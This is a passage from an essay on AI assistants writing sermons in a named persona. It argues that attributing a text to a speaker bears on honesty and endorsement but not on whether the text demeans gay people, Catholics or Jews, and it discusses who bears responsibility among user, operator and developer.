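This suggests that naming the speaker can settle whether an assistant is honest and whether it endorses a view, but not whether the text demeans anyone. Two sermons can test the idea.

Suppose an assistant writes a sermon that calls gay people vermin, under the heading "Fictional sermon by a Baptist pastor. These are not the assistant's views." Nobody who reads the heading could accuse the assistant of lying or of agreeing with the sermon. But attributing the opinion to a pastor doesn't make it any less degrading to a gay reader.

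Suppose the assistant writes a restrained sermon with no heading to name the speaker. It says that Paul counts same-sex acts among the sins from which everyone in the church, including the preacher, needs rescue. Someone finds the page on a photocopier, learns that ChatGPT wrote it, and concludes that ChatGPT considers gay sex sinful. A one-line heading would have prevented that mistake, but even without one, the sermon doesn't call anyone vermin. Some gay readers will think that even this sermon demeans them, and if they are right, a heading wouldn't fix that.

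The two sermons support the idea, but it needs qualifying. Attribution makes a quotation honest only if the attribution is accurate and the audience understands it. It also doesn't rule out endorsement, because a speaker can use someone else's words to make their own point. Goffman noticed that people often support what they are saying with a proverb, appealing to an anonymous authority beyond themselves. Believers can use a verse in the same way, and so can an assistant that volunteers one.

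Naming a speaker can also affect how much a text demeans people, as Langton's examples suggest. A condemnation from God or a bishop carries more weight with believers than one from a stranger. Naming a speaker can't make the vermin sermon acceptable, but the purpose it is used for sometimes can. If a teacher uses it in a lesson on propaganda, with notes that take apart each of its claims, students learn to recognize the technique. The notes make this use acceptable, whether the teacher credits the sermon to a Baptist, a politician or nobody.

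### Who picks the speaker, and which speakers count?

If naming the speaker can't settle whether a text demeans people, the dispute will move to the choice of speaker. A user who types "speak as a Baptist pastor" makes that choice, but in a church's app the church may already have made it. Under OpenAI's rules, the church's instructions outrank the user's, so a gay visitor who asks the app for an affirming pastor may not get one.

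Someone also has to decide which traditions an assistant may speak for, and a tradition's name doesn't specify how harsh the sermon should be. Few people would object to "speak as a Catholic bishop", but "speak as a Baptist pastor" covers both a Southern Baptist who wants to preach the mild sermon on Romans and the members of the church that picketed funerals with signs saying that God hates gay people.

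If a developer let assistants speak only for established religions, it would have to decide which ones count, and that would favor large, old churches over small, new ones. If it accepted any tradition a user named, someone could invent one during the conversation: "In my church, we teach that gay people are vermin." Either policy makes permission depend on a label that the assistant can do little to check.

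A better approach is to let the tradition determine the doctrine but apply the same limits to what the text may call people, whoever the speaker is. A Catholic sermon would then differ from a Baptist one in its arguments, but neither could call gay people diseased. Developers also have a practical reason to test whether these limits hold, since giving a model a persona can change which requests it refuses.

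### Changing the target

We can test whether attribution justifies a text by keeping the attribution and changing the group the text condemns. The Westminster Confession of 1646, a founding document of Presbyterianism, called the pope the Antichrist, though many American Presbyterians have since removed the phrase. An assistant should quote the original for a historian and explain why Protestants of the time believed it. If a user asks whether the pope is the Antichrist, the assistant shouldn't say yes in its own voice.

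An assistant that writes the mild sermon on Romans should also write a sermon in the voice of a seventeenth-century Presbyterian arguing that the papacy has no basis in scripture. It should refuse to have the same character call Catholics vermin. If it writes harsh text about one group but not the other, naming the speaker can't be the reason, because both texts name one.

In *On the Jews and Their Lies* (1543), Martin Luther urged rulers to burn synagogues. A student of the Reformation needs his exact words, but most people would be appalled if an assistant wrote a new sermon in the same spirit because the user typed "speak as Martin Luther". Anyone who thinks "speak as a Baptist pastor" excuses a sermon calling gay people diseased would have to explain why Luther's name wouldn't excuse one calling Jews diseased.

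The test is also uncomfortable for people who defend the mild sermon. The closest match to "gay sex is sinful" is something like "Jews sin by practising Judaism after the coming of Christ", rather than an attack on the pope. The statement about Jews condemns conduct at the centre of their lives without insulting them. Some Christians have preached this, and many people who would let an assistant write the sermon on Romans would hesitate over this one. They could decide that the assistant should write both, or that they have been too relaxed about the sermon on Romans. A believer might reply that people can change their religion but not their orientation. That gives the gay critic another reason to object to the sermon on Romans, since its gay listeners can't leave the group it concerns.

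Equal treatment doesn't require the view that all hateful speech is equally wrong. Lepoutre (2022) starts from sermons delivered to the Nation of Islam in the 1980s and concludes that hateful speech by members of oppressed groups can do serious harm, because speakers with little power in society as a whole may have a good deal of it locally. But he sees an important moral difference between their speech and the hate speech of oppressors.

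By this reasoning, a gay activist's text calling evangelicals vermin could do real damage and still be less wrong than an evangelical's text calling gay people vermin. But it is hard for an assistant to know who is oppressed. A Muslim in a European city may belong to a mistreated minority and also preach against gay relationships to a teenager who has nowhere else to go. An assistant can't judge the balance of power in every town, so refusing to write dehumanizing text about either group is the safer rule.

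### Who answers for the result?

Nobody can fine or dismiss an AI assistant, so responsibility for what it writes has to fall on people and companies. Naming the pastor as the speaker identifies one of them, but others may also be responsible.

Two of OpenAI's risk categories, harmful instructions from the user and errors in carrying out a task, help divide the responsibility. A pastor who asks for a sermon calling gay people diseased is responsible for requesting and preaching it, and the developer is responsible for a model that writes it. If he asks for a mild sermon and the model adds an invented statistic about disease, the mistake is mainly the developer's, but the pastor still has a duty to check such a claim before he repeats it in church.

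An operator is responsible for the choices it builds into its product. If a church's app has a persona that insults gay visitors, the church can't blame the visitors for the persona, which they neither wrote nor saw. The developer shares the blame if its model followed an instruction that the developer's own rules forbid.

OpenAI and Anthropic both shape what their assistants write, so they differ less than their descriptions of those assistants suggest. OpenAI describes its assistant as "fundamentally a tool", which might suggest that responsibility lies with whoever uses it. This is harder to argue about Claude, because Anthropic writes that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour and that Claude is in many ways "a direct embodiment" of the company's mission. But OpenAI also trains its models to follow a long specification that covers how they write about protected groups. Unlike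 a hammer's manufacturer, it has a great deal of influence over how its product does each job, including which words appear in the pastor's draft.

A pastor who preaches a cruel sermon is fully responsible for preaching it, even if software wrote every word. This doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility for a model that keeps producing such sermons. The pastor can apologize to a boy in his congregation and preach differently the next week, but only the developer can change what its model writes for other churches.
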